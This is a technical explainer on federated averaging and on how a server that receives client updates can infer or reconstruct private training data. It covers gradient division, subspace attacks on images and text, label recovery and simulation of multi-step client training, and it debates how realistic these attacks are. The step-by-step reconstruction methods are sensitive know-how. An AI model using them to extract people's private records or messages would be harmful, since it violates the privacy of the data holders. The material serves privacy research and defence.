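# Federated averaging and what an honest-but-curious server can learn from it

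## How federated averaging works and what the server sees

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate holders, called clients, which can be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a new shared model and sends it back out. Federated averaging, or FedAvg, is the best-known way to combine the results. The server averages what the clients send, usually giving more weight to clients with more data. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), a review of industrial systems, places FedAvg and its variants among the most popular algorithms in practice. Google, Apple and Meta have all built production systems for federated learning.

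A common example is the phone keyboard that suggests the next word. The best training text for it is what people type on their phones, which differs considerably from Wikipedia and other public text. This text needs no labelling, because each word a person types is the correct prediction for the words before it. It also includes passwords, web addresses and private messages. Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, was an early adopter of federated learning for this reason. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle in which hundreds to thousands of available phones download the current model, train it on local text and upload what changed, and the server averages the uploads. *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction* (Hard, Rao and colleagues, 2018) compared this with conventional training on a server. The federated model had better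 recall, meaning it predicted more of the words people went on to type, which the paper attributed to the better data on the phones. Google has since put a successor system into production, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), but the older one shows federated averaging in its usual form.

### The algorithm

FedAvg comes from the work that introduced the term federated learning. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, start from K clients, where client k holds nₖ examples and all clients together hold n. Write w for the model's parameters and Fₖ(w) for the average loss (the size of the model's errors) on client k's examples. The aim is to make

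f(w) = Σₖ (nₖ/n) Fₖ(w)

as small as possible. The weights nₖ/n make every example count equally, whoever holds it.

Training proceeds in rounds. In each one:

1. The server picks a random fraction C of the clients, the round's cohort, and sends them the current model w.
2. Each client in the cohort splits its data into batches of size B and goes through all of them E times. Each full pass is an epoch. After every batch the client computes the gradient, a list of numbers giving how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and moves the parameters a small step the other way. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.
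3. Client k returns its trained model wₖ.
4. The server computes the new shared model w′ = Σₖ (nₖ/n) wₖ.

A client with 600 examples, batches of 10 and five epochs takes 300 steps before it sends anything. In the 2017 paper's pseudocode, the last sum runs over all K clients, although only the clients selected for that round return models. For the averaging weights to add up to one, n must be the total number of examples those selected clients hold.

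The last step is often easier to describe using the update, Δₖ = wₖ − w, which is the client's model after training minus the model it received. Because the weights nₖ/n add up to one, the step is the same as w′ = w + Σₖ (nₖ/n) Δₖ. The server can learn the same things whether clients send models or updates, because it sent out w and can subtract it.

FedSGD is the special case with one local step on one batch. Each client treats its whole dataset as a single batch and goes through it once, so that wₖ = w − ηgₖ, where gₖ is the gradient of Fₖ at w. Averaging gives

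w′ = w − η Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ.

If every client takes part, the sum is exactly the gradient of f, and the round is one step of ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data. Later papers, including *GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025), let the client use a smaller batch for its one step. In both cases, the server can recover each client's gradient with a single division, gₖ = −Δₖ/η. This no longer works when clients take several local steps, because each update is then a sum of gradients taken at different points, most of which the server never sees.

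Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks does not necessarily produce a good network. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was far worse than either network when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either. In each round of FedAvg, all clients likewise start from the same parameters, w.

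### The 2017 experiments

The extra local steps were meant to reduce communication. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 megabyte per second or less and to join only a few rounds a day. They considered computation on the phone negligible by comparison, so they measured the training required by the number of communication rounds.

Their tests used four datasets. They divided MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, among 100 clients with 600 images each, either shuffled or sorted so that most clients had only two of the ten digits. For the works of Shakespeare, they treated each speaking role with at least two lines as a client, 1,146 in all, and trained a model to predict the next character of text. They split CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, among 100 clients. The largest test used 10 million public posts from a social network, grouped by author into more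 than 500,000 clients, with 200 clients per round and a model that predicted the next word. The table compares FedSGD with the fastest FedAvg setting they reported for the same share of clients per round.

| Task and target accuracy | Division of the data | FedSGD rounds | FedAvg rounds | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 99% | shuffled | 626 | 18 | 35-fold |
| MNIST digits, 99% | about two digits per client | 483 | 173 | 2.8-fold |
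| Shakespeare, 54% | shuffled | 2,488 | 192 | 13-fold |
| Shakespeare, 54% | by speaking role | 3,906 | 41 | 95-fold |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 80% | shuffled | 3,750 | 280 | 13-fold |
| Social-network posts, 10.5% | by author | 820 | 35 | 23-fold |

McMahan and colleagues summarised the reduction in rounds as 10- to 100-fold. Most rows fall in that range, but those for digits sorted by label do not. Some settings there did worse than FedSGD, including five epochs with the whole local dataset as one batch, which took 1,000 rounds. On Shakespeare, very long local training could also make progress stall or reverse. The more natural division of Shakespeare, by speaking role, gave the largest reduction. McMahan and colleagues guessed that this was because some roles have a lot of text, which makes local training on them especially useful.

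None of these experiments measured what the uploads revealed. The 2017 paper's privacy argument is that an update is the minimum needed to improve one particular model, that the server has no reason to keep it after use, and that it can never contain more information about a person than the raw data did. The server can also average updates without knowing who sent them, so clients could send them through an anonymising network such as Tor.

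These points are correct but fairly weak. An update that revealed a client's entire dataset would still contain no more information than the dataset, and removing the sender's name does little if the content identifies the sender. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that the strength of the privacy benefit depends on what the updates contain. In a footnote, they described a model with a separate weight for each word in the vocabulary. Its gradient is non-zero only for words that occur in the text, so a single gradient reveals which words the user has typed. They thought the sum of many gradients from a denser network would be harder to attack, though still possible. They left cryptographic protection and formal guarantees to future work. Five years later, in *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) recovered typed words from updates to Gboard's next-word model.

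### The honest-but-curious server

An honest-but-curious server sends every client the agreed model, averages correctly and publishes the true result, but it also keeps and analyses everything it receives. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) defines the adversary as someone with root access to the server who can inspect all messages sent to it, in every round, but cannot tamper with the training. This could be the company that operates the server, a single employee or an intruder. Clients cannot detect the adversary because they receive exactly the messages an innocent server would send.

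A malicious server can also send out altered parameters that make the returned updates more revealing. Definitions of "honest-but-curious" differ, however. *ARES* (2026) classifies servers that manipulate the model's architecture as malicious. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) counts a server as honest-but-curious even if it chooses an architecture that makes reconstruction easier, provided it announces the design to everyone before training and leaves the clients' local procedure unchanged. The stricter definition is more useful for judging FedAvg itself because it isolates what ordinary training reveals.

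An eavesdropper on the network is a much weaker adversary than the server. Ordinary encryption between client and server largely shuts out the eavesdropper, but it does nothing against the server, which is the intended recipient. A curious client is between the two in strength. It receives the shared model in each round it joins and can subtract one round's model from the next to get the cohort's average update. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) studied this attacker in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* and pointed out that it may learn something about the training data without being able to trace that information to one participant.

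The server's view, meaning all the messages and side information it holds, includes much more. Carletti and colleagues list what an attack can normally use: the model and its starting parameters, each client's update, the task, the type of data, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of local steps. They also list a public dataset resembling the clients' data, which is easy to find for tasks such as face recognition. The server also has nₖ, which it needs to compute the weighted average.

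Organisations limit who can see clients' updates. In the 2023 Gboard system, according to Zhang and colleagues, the aggregation service did not log individual updates or grant access to them, and it discarded network addresses before aggregating. These are rules and access controls on a machine that could otherwise read the updates. They reduce the number of people who could act as the curious server without changing what that server could learn.

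### What the server might learn

In the most direct leak, the server reconstructs a training example, such as a photograph or a sentence, from an update. This technique is called gradient inversion. The other kinds of leakage reveal less but can still do harm.

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to determine whether it was in the training data. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was included is close to learning their diagnosis. Melis and colleagues identified which location histories had been used to train a model that predicted gender, with 99% precision and without missing any.

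Property inference reveals facts about a client's data that may not be evident from any single record and may be unrelated to the model's task. Melis and colleagues used updates from a model trained to recognise gender or race in photographs to infer whether the people in the training photographs wore glasses. They could also detect whether a particular person appeared in a batch, scoring 0.9 even when half the photographs showed other people, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. A network trained for one task also learns to represent many other features of its data, and these affect its updates. The attacker in these experiments was another participant, so a server receiving the same updates could do at least as well.

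When an update arrives over an identified connection, the server can attribute anything it extracts to that client. But the server may also have a record from elsewhere, know that some client trained on it, and want to find out which one. *Source Inference Attacks* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of hospitals that jointly train a model to diagnose COVID-19, where linking a patient's record to a hospital in a high-risk area could expose the patient to discrimination. In the paper's attack, the server runs the record through each client's returned model and picks the client whose model has the smallest loss on it, because a model usually does better on examples it has just trained on. This identified the right client in up to 67.1% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. The attack works best when local models overfit, which happens mostly when clients' data differ. It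 requires each client's separate model, so it can't be done with only the average.

### Phones and institutions

Federated learning runs in two quite different settings, which Avent and colleagues call cross-device and cross-silo. The figures below are typical orders of magnitude for each setting.

| | Phones (cross-device) | Institutions (cross-silo) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | a million to 10 billion | 2 to 100 |
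| Clients in one round | 50 to 5,000 | possibly all of them |
| Participation | often once per training task | possibly every round |
| Identity | no client identifiers | each client has a name or address |
| Reliability | 5% or more drop out of a round | few failures |

The participation and identity rows matter most for what the server can learn. A hospital in a group of five sends its update under its own name every round, so the server can compare its updates over time. A phone may send only one update, but some take part again. Daly and colleagues report that one Japanese language model for Gboard was trained for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each, and that 8.5 million different phones contributed. If every round had its full cohort, each phone took part about 2.3 times on average. In an English model trained under the same older system, a phone could take part up to eight times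 in 5,000 rounds.

The settings also differ in how many people each client's data concerns. A phone's update usually concerns one person, so hiding the client hides the person. A hospital's update concerns thousands of patients. A fact about the hospital's data as a whole may be harmless to each of them, but a fact about one record may be serious even if nobody learns which hospital it came from. The number of participants also affects what a fellow participant can see. In the image experiments of Melis and colleagues, inference from the combined update became less accurate with more than about a dozen participants, but with Yelp reviews, a participant could still identify many authors among 30.

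The European Union's *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025) says that reconstructing training data from gradients or parameters is difficult and in most cases may not be possible. It also says that nobody should assume the exchanged data is anonymous without examining the particular system.

### The server's view and the published result

A small example shows how much depends on where one stands. Take a model with a single parameter, currently 5, and three clients with 10, 30 and 60 examples. Local training moves their copies to 7, 4 and 5.5, so their updates are 2, −1 and 0.5. The weighted average is

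0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2,

and the new parameter is 5.2.

An outsider who sees the model before and after the round learns only the weighted average, 0.2. The three updates could have been 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, or 2, 0 and 0, or −4, 2 and 0. For any two clients' updates, some value of the third gives the same average. If the client with 60 examples knows the counts, it can subtract its own contribution, but that leaves 0.1a + 0.3b = −0.1 for the other two, which has infinitely many solutions. If there were only one other client, the subtraction would reveal that client's update exactly.

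The same ambiguity exists in a real model, where the average gives one equation per parameter, with one unknown for each client in the cohort. This protects clients less than it seems to, because many of the combinations of updates that fit the average could not have come from training on real data.

The server doesn't have to infer the individual updates from the average. It received 2, −1 and 0.5, with the counts 10, 30 and 60, before it computed 0.2. If this was a FedSGD round with a learning rate of 0.1, it can also compute the three gradients, which are −20, 10 and −5. The server still has all these values even if it publishes only the average.

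Both the published result and the server's view need protection. The published result is the new model, which goes to clients and eventually to the public. The server's view is everything the server held while producing that model. Anyone with the server's view can compute the published result, but not the reverse, so a guarantee about the published result may not limit what the server can learn. *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), from the UK government's data-ethics centre, CDEI, uses "input privacy" for keeping the updates from whoever aggregates them and "output privacy" for limiting what the finished model reveals. *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), from the UK's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, lists an attacker who observes a single client's update separately from one who observes how the model changes over time.

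From 2022, Google trained some of Gboard's language models with noise that limits how much a released model can depend on any one user. The server added this noise after aggregating users' updates, so the noise did not hide those updates from the server. To hide them, Google used secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only their sum.

In the successor system, phones upload encrypted training data, and the training runs inside trusted execution environments, processors designed to keep even the machine's operator from reading what they compute. According to Daly and colleagues, the operator sees the released results and which uploads each round uses, but not the contents of those uploads. This protection depends on the hardware, which they acknowledge has known limitations. In 2019 Avent and colleagues, many of them also at Google, strongly advised against sending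 raw examples to such hardware when clients could send gradients, because the gradients would reveal less if the hardware failed.

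## Why a single update reveals training data

When a client takes only one local step, its update gives the server the gradient. How much the gradient reveals depends on the network and on the number of examples used to compute it. If the gradient comes from a single example and the network has a certain common type of layer, the server can recover the data by division.

### One example

A fully connected layer turns an input x into outputs z = Wx + b. Each output belongs to one neuron, which has its own row of weights in W and its own bias in b. During training, the client computes how much the loss would change if each output rose slightly. Call this number the error signal and write δᵢ for its value at neuron i. Since zᵢ = Wᵢ·x + bᵢ, the chain rule gives

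gradient for the weights of neuron i = δᵢx,

gradient for the bias of neuron i = δᵢ.

Dividing the first by the second leaves x.

For an input of (0.2, 0.9) and an error signal of 0.5, the weight gradients are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the bias gradient is 0.5. The server recovers the input by computing 0.10/0.5 = 0.2 and 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. It doesn't need the label, the loss function or the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, the update contains −0.010, −0.045 and −0.05, and dividing the first two by the third gives the same result.

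The division fails only where the error signal is zero. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a layer followed by a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron with a negative output then has no error signal, and its ratio is 0/0. One active neuron is enough to recover x, and a layer usually has hundreds. If the layer is the first in the network, x is the data itself, such as the pixels of a photograph or the columns of a patient record. Deeper in the network, x is an intermediate representation, and the server still has to work back from it to the data.

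### Several examples

Clients usually average the gradients over a batch of examples. Suppose the batch includes a second example, (0.8, 0.3), with an error signal of 0.3 at the same neuron. The two examples' weight gradients sum to 0.34 and 0.54, and their bias gradients sum to 0.8. Averaging halves all three sums, which doesn't change their ratios. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient therefore gives (0.425, 0.675), a mixture of five-eighths of the first input and three-eighths of the second.

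Another neuron mixes the same inputs in different proportions. If its error signals are −0.2 and 0.6, the ratio is (1.1, 0). A layer of 500 neurons can therefore give the server up to 500 mixtures of the same two inputs, in proportions the server doesn't know.

It does know something about where the inputs lie. Put the weight gradients of all neurons into a matrix G, with one row per neuron. Then

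G = DXᵀ,

where each column of X is one example's input and the matching column of D holds its error signals. *SPEAR* (2024) uses the fact that the rank of G, its number of independent directions, cannot exceed the batch size. A small colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. For a batch of 16, the gradient normally confines all the photographs to a known 16-dimensional subspace, so the server has to find 16 coefficients for each photograph instead of 3,072 pixel values. The rank usually also reveals the batch size.

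Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, add the further restriction that the proportions of the mixture in each ratio add up to one, which places the ratios on the smallest flat surface through the inputs. In the two-example case, the two inputs have two numbers each and span the whole plane, so the rank argument excludes nothing. But the coordinates of both ratios, (0.425, 0.675) and (1.1, 0), add up to 1.1, as do those of both inputs, so the server learns the line on which the inputs lie.

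Once the batch is as large as the input's dimension, the subspace fills the whole space and the rank no longer helps the server. This takes thousands of examples for photographs, but only 20 patients for a table of patient records with 20 columns. Diana and colleagues note that batches smaller than the input dimension are rare for tabular data.

### Labels from the last layer

The last layer of a classifier has one output per class, and the softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities. With the usual cross-entropy loss, each class's error signal is its predicted probability, minus 1 if it is the correct class. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second is correct, the error signals are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. Only the correct class has a negative error signal. The last layer's bias gradient is the list of these signals, so the server can identify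 the label by finding the negative entry.

In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) credit Zhao and colleagues (2020) with the method for a single image and Yin and colleagues (2021) with its extension to batches. In a batch, the entry for a class is its average predicted probability minus its share of the examples, so a negative entry proves that the class is present. But Huang and colleagues say neither method shows how many images share a label, or which ones. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so every batch of more than ten images repeats at least one label.

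In a language model trained to predict the next word, the labels are the client's text, shifted by one position. LAMP, an older text attack, assumes that the server knows the labels. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) could not apply LAMP unchanged to such a model, because the labels would already contain the text that the attack is meant to recover.

### Gradient matching

Many networks begin with convolutions or other operations for which simple division doesn't work. The server can still guess an input, compute the gradient that this guess would produce, and compare it with the gradient it received. It then adjusts the guess to reduce the difference and repeats. Formally, it looks for the input x that minimises

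d(∇L(x, y), g) + αR(x).

Here g is the client's gradient, ∇L(x, y) is the gradient for the guess x with label y, and d is a distance between the two. R is a prior that penalizes inputs unlike real data, and α sets its weight. The server has the model, so it can do all this on its own machines.

Zhu and colleagues introduced this attack in 2019. They used Euclidean distance and no prior, and treated the label as another unknown. According to Huang and colleagues, the attack recovered batches of up to eight small images from simple networks but did not extend to high-resolution images or to larger networks with ReLUs. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues changed the distance and added a prior. Their distance depends only on the angle between the two gradients, not their lengths. Their prior, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images over noise.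 With these changes, the attack could recover either a single photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection of much larger images, or low-resolution images in batches of up to 100.

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single attack takes around 10,000 iterations, and about ten times as many if the attacker also has to tune the attack's settings. The search isn't guaranteed to find the client's data. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* includes reconstructions in which the patches of a photograph are in the wrong places but the gradient is nearly the same as the original's, so a close gradient match is weak evidence that the attack succeeded.

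Some later attacks search only among the outputs of an image generator trained on similar pictures. The results are more realistic, but some of the realism comes from the generator, not the client. To separate the two, Valadi and colleagues started their attack from the true image with varying amounts of noise added. Two models, Swin-T and SwinV2-T, gave accurate reconstructions from any starting point. For three others, the reconstruction was only about as good as the starting image, so most of the detail had not come from the gradient.

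### Separating a batch of images

The subspace methods use more of the gradient's structure. Suppose a third neuron in the earlier example is active for the first input and inactive for the second. Its ratio is (0.2, 0.9), so the server recovers the first input exactly. But in a batch of 20, if each neuron is active for about half the examples, only about one neuron in 52,000 is active for exactly one example.

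*SPEAR* relies on a coincidence that is easier to find, in which one example leaves a small random set of neurons inactive. The server first factors the gradient as G = LR, which standard linear algebra can do in many ways. The true factors D and Xᵀ differ from L and R only by an unknown square matrix Q, with D = LQ and Xᵀ = Q⁻¹R. For a batch of 20, the server looks for a column of Q by picking 19 neurons at random and solving for the direction q that makes Lq zero at all of them. If one example leaves all 19 inactive, q is that example's column of Q, up to scale. This happens about once in 26,000 tries. The server can recognise a correct direction because Lq is then zero at about half of all the neurons, whereas a wrong direction gives few zeros. It then uses the bias gradient to find the scale.

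This recovered batches of up to about 25 images exactly, including ImageNet photographs, in around a minute each. But the number of tries roughly doubles with every image added to the batch. *SPEAR++* (2025) replaces the random draws with an optimisation that moves q towards directions with many zeros. The test networks were fully connected, had three hidden layers and classified CIFAR-10 images. With 4,000 neurons per layer, the attack recovered all 100 test batches of 150 images almost perfectly, but only 7% of batches of 210. With 1,000 neurons per layer, it succeeded on every batch of 65 images, 41% of batches of 100 and none of 150.

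These results apply directly to networks that start with a fully connected ReLU layer. Modern image classifiers seldom start this way. Such layers are common in models for tabular data, but batches for those models often contain more examples than the data has columns.

Bouros and Liavas don't need the zeros. They run gradient matching but either restrict the guesses to the subspace or add a penalty for guesses outside it, and they apply the same constraint at every fully connected layer. On a three-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with unknown labels, they measured the visual difference between the original and reconstructed images with LPIPS, which is 0 for identical images. At a batch size of 64, plain gradient matching scored 0.482 and their best variant scored 0.206. At 256, every method scored close to 0.6. The gain can also disappear at smaller batch sizes. On Tiny-ImageNet, whose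 photographs are somewhat larger, ten or fewer neurons in the second layer were active, too few to estimate the subspace, and an earlier attack did better from a batch size of 32 upwards.

They also attacked VGG-16, a pretrained convolutional network that ends in fully connected layers. They tried to recover the representation entering those layers, which a further attack would have to turn back into an image. For batches of 16 with unknown labels, the best variant's reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the true representations, where 1 means a perfect match in direction. The earlier attack scored 0.948 but did better on larger batches.

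### Recovering text

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each as a list of d numbers, called its embedding, where d is the model's hidden dimension. The server can test every possible token because there are far fewer of them than possible photographs.

*DAGER* (2024) applies the rank argument to the attention layers of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. These layers contain linear maps, so the gradient of one such map gives the subspace spanned by the embeddings of the client's tokens, provided the batch has fewer than d tokens in total. An embedding that was not in the batch almost never lies in this subspace. The attack then proceeds as follows:

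1. The server checks every token in the vocabulary, at every position, against the first attention layer's subspace and keeps those that fit.
2. It takes the possible first tokens, runs them through the first block of the model and checks the results against the second layer's subspace.
3. It extends each surviving beginning by one token, checks again, and continues until nothing more fits.

The third step works because, in models that generate text, a token's representation depends only on the tokens before it. For one batch of 32 sentences on GPT-2, the first check reduced about 50,000 possible opening tokens to fewer than 300, and the second left only the 32 correct ones.

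*DAGER* measures success with ROUGE-1, the percentage of individual words that overlap between the reconstruction and the original. For GPT-2, with d = 768, the score was at least 98% on three datasets at a batch size of 32. At a batch size of 64, it was 100% on the dataset with the shortest texts but 2.8% on film reviews, whose tokens exceeded the limit. For LLaMa-2 7B, with d = 4,096, the score was still at least 98% at a batch size of 128. The limit applies to the total number of tokens, so longer texts reach it with fewer documents. Eight documents of 512 tokens each would fill 4,096 dimensions.

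The check depends on high-precision gradients. When Kalikman and colleagues stored the gradients of Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT in a common 16-bit format, *DAGER* recovered nothing. Their own attack, TIGER, starts from random embeddings, moves them towards the subspaces of the first 15 layers, and then picks the nearest real tokens, rather than accepting or rejecting tokens one at a time. At a batch size of four, the lower precision reduced TIGER's ROUGE-1 score from 99.1% to 94.5%.

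TIGER also works on encoders. In these models, every token's representation depends on the whole text, so the server can't recover a sentence word by word. Even if *DAGER* found all the tokens of two 16-token passages, it would have to try about 10³⁵ arrangements in the encoder that Kalikman and colleagues tested. TIGER adjusts all the tokens together and adds a term that stops several passages from converging on the same one. For 16 passages of 16 tokens, it recovered 60% of the tokens, against 23% for LAMP, and scored 51% on a measure that also accounts for word order.

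### Low-rank adapters

Clients often adapt a large pretrained model by training only small added matrices, known as low-rank adapters or LoRA, so their updates contain far fewer numbers. *DAGER* still scored 94 to 95% with adapters of rank 256, but according to *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, it works only if the batch has no more tokens than the adapters' rank.

Images are harder to recover. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* tested a pretrained ViT-Small, a transformer for images, with adapters and a batch of one CIFAR-10 image. The attacker knew the label and had a generator trained on similar images. The reconstructions averaged 15.8 decibels in peak signal-to-noise ratio, or a typical pixel error of about 16% of the brightness range. When the server had added trainable position information to every layer, the average rose to 25.9 decibels, an error of about 5%. That change makes the update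 more revealing, so only the 15.8-decibel result applies to an honest-but-curious server under the stricter definition.

The table lists the main results for passive attacks. Only *SPEAR++* reports the share of batches recovered. The other figures are averages, except for the largest batch that *SPEAR* recovered exactly.

| Attack | Model | Batch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SPEAR* | fully connected, ReLU | up to about 25 images | exact |
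| *SPEAR++* | fully connected, ReLU, 4,000 neurons wide | 150 images | 100% of batches |
| Bouros and Liavas | fully connected, trained on CIFAR-10 | 64 images | LPIPS 0.206 |
| *DAGER* | LLaMa-2 7B | 128 texts | 98–99.7% of words |
| Kalikman and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B-IT | 8 passages of 16 tokens | 92% of tokens |
| Kalikman and colleagues | EmbeddingGemma-300M, an encoder | 16 passages of 16 tokens | 60% of tokens |
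| *Breaking the Privacy Promise* | ViT-Small with adapters, unmodified | 1 image | 15.8 decibels |

### Recognising a correct reconstruction

Researchers score reconstructions by comparing them with the originals, which the server doesn't have. Someone running the server can judge whether a reconstructed photograph or sentence is plausible, but in tabular data, a wrong patient record may look just as plausible as a right one. Diana and colleagues argue that this difficulty has made tabular data seem safer than it is.

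One earlier method for tabular data repeats the attack 10 to 30 times and treats the values that vary least as the most reliable, which is slow and still only a rule of thumb. *SPEAR* has a better test, in which the server runs a reconstruction through the layer and checks that it activates exactly the neurons with non-zero error signals, as a correct one must. Diana and colleagues' attack certifies each record it recovers, even in large batches of tabular data, but it is an active attack because the server has to send out specially chosen parameters.

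### The dispute over realistic conditions

The risk has already affected decisions about real projects. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the local models might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the providers did not extend the project. Critics of research on these attacks say it relies on conditions a real server wouldn't have.

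Huang and colleagues made the first systematic case for this in 2021. They found that Geiping and colleagues' attack relied on two strong assumptions. The first was that the server knows the labels. The second was that it knows the mean and variance that batch normalisation layers compute from the current batch and use to rescale their inputs. The attack's code gave the server these private statistics along with the gradient, although federated learning doesn't require clients to share them. Without the statistics, reconstructions of 16 CIFAR-10 images lost detail, and a single ImageNet photograph became unrecognisable. Without the labels, reconstructions of a batch of 16 also got worse. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) raised the related problem that earlier attacks treated the statistics as fixed, whereas clients' statistics change during training and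 affect the gradients they send.

Valadi and colleagues have since shown that a server can often calculate the missing statistics. Many clients return a running average that combines 90% of the old value, which the server sent them, with 10% of the new batch's value. If the server sent a mean of 2.0 and gets back 2.1, the batch's mean was 10 × 2.1 − 9 × 2.0 = 3.0. This calculation is exact for a single local step, but a client can prevent it by not sending its running averages.

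Other work has removed more of the assumptions, at least for some models. DAGER, TIGER and SPEAR++ don't use labels. Labels still matter a great deal for VGG-16. At a batch size of 128, they raised the similarity for one of Bouros and Liavas's variants from 0.676 to 0.982. Bouros and Liavas also found that the server doesn't need to know the exact batch size. Guessing 32 when the true size was 16 improved one variant's LPIPS from 0.161 to 0.034, provided the server could discard the surplus images. Kalikman and colleagues, however, assume that the server knows the number of texts and the length of each.

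The attacks also work on trained models. Bouros and Liavas trained their small network for 20 epochs before attacking it, and Gemma was fully pretrained. In *DAGER*, fine-tuning GPT-2 for two epochs before the attack lowered the score at a batch size of 32 from 98.0% to 96.4%.

The strongest evidence that a single update can fail to reveal training data also comes from Valadi and colleagues, who ran gradient matching on six types of modern image model. The conditions favoured the attacker, with one image per batch and known labels. On standard ImageNet models, only Swin-T gave a partly recognisable picture. ConvNeXt-T and SwinV2-T gave traces of colour, and MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 gave almost pure noise. Three object detectors also resisted the attack under normal training. Small design choices made a large difference. One version of ResNet18 was vulnerable, while another of the same size,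 with the operations in a different order, was not.

An attack may fail only because its search was poor. One test for this follows a path from random noise to the true image and checks at each point whether a step towards the image improves the match more than any of ten random steps of equal length. For the detectors, a random step did better about 90% of the time, so a search would have had little to guide it. But for versions of ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T adapted to small images, the step towards the true image was nearly always best, and the attack still failed. For those two models, the failure is weaker evidence that the data is safe, because a better search might succeed.

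These negative results cover gradient matching without learned priors. Valadi and colleagues say the results do not extend to GradViT, an attack that reconstructed full-size ImageNet photographs from a vision transformer using another pretrained network. They also leave open whether the results apply to other types of data. Their image models became harder to attack as the designs grew more complex. For text, the trend so far is the opposite, since a larger hidden dimension in a language model lets the server recover more tokens from a single gradient.

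## Whether several local training steps hide the data

When a client takes many local steps, the server receives their combined update instead of the single gradient it would receive in FedSGD. This defeats attacks built for one gradient. Attacks that account for the local training still recover many images, although researchers have shown this mainly with small networks in the first rounds of training.

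### The hidden steps

For one client, write w₀ for the model it receives and w₁, w₂, …, wₛ for its model after each of s local steps. Let gᵢ be the gradient the client computes at wᵢ, on whichever batch it uses there. The update is

Δ = wₛ − w₀ = −η(g₀ + g₁ + … + gₛ₋₁).

Dividing the client's weight change by −ηs gives the average of its s gradients. The server could treat this average as a gradient at the starting weights w₀ and apply gradient matching, but the client computed only the first gradient, g₀, at those weights.

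Suppose a model has one parameter w and a loss of (w − x)²/2, so its gradient is w − x. The client's data is x = 4, the model starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. Two local steps take the model to 2 and then to 3, with an average gradient of −3. Since the gradient at 0 is −x, a server that ignores the local steps concludes that x = 3. If it instead works through both steps with x unknown, it finds that the model ends at 0.75x. Setting this equal to 3 gives the correct value, x = 4.

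The final model also depends on the order of the data. If the client holds two examples, 4 and 8, and takes one step on each, the model ends at 5 if 4 comes first and at 4 if 8 comes first.

*Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) describes three difficulties for an attacker. The server never sees the weights at which the client computed most of its gradients. It doesn't know which examples shared a batch, and the client reshuffles them every epoch. Labels are also harder to infer, because the last layer's gradient depends on the model's predicted probabilities, and both these probabilities and the labels in the batch change with every step.

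### Simulating the client

Their attack deals with the unseen weights by repeating the client's training on made-up data:

1. The server estimates how many of the client's examples have each label and assigns the labels to batches at random.
2. It creates a separate set of random images for each epoch. For 10 epochs of 50 images, this makes 500 images.
3. It trains a copy of w₀ on these images with the client's learning rate, batch size and number of epochs.
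4. It measures the angle between the resulting update and the real one.
5. It works backwards through the whole simulated training to find how each pixel affected the mismatch, adjusts the pixels and returns to step 3.
6. After 200 repetitions, it matches up the images from different epochs and averages them.

To deal with the unknown batches, the server also uses the fact that a client goes through the same examples in every epoch, so the reconstructed images should be the same set each time. The server doesn't know which image in one epoch corresponds to which in another, so it compares quantities that don't depend on order. For handwriting, Dimitrov and colleagues used the average of all the images in an epoch and penalised differences between epochs. For colour photographs, they passed the images through random filters and compared the largest value at each position.

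A simpler version of the attack uses one set of images for every epoch. On handwriting with 100 local steps, it recovered 59.9% of the images, compared with 65.5% for the full attack, which uses separate images for each epoch and the penalty. Separate images without the penalty recovered only 50.6%. On colour photographs, the separate images mattered much more than the penalty. The shared set recovered 15.7%, separate images without the penalty 56.4%, and the full attack 58.8%.

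For the labels, they adapted a method for single gradients by Geng and colleagues. Let pⱼ be the average probability the model gives to class j, O the average sum of the values entering the last layer, and Gⱼ the sum of that layer's weight gradients for class j. Then the share of examples with label j is approximately

pⱼ − Gⱼ/O.

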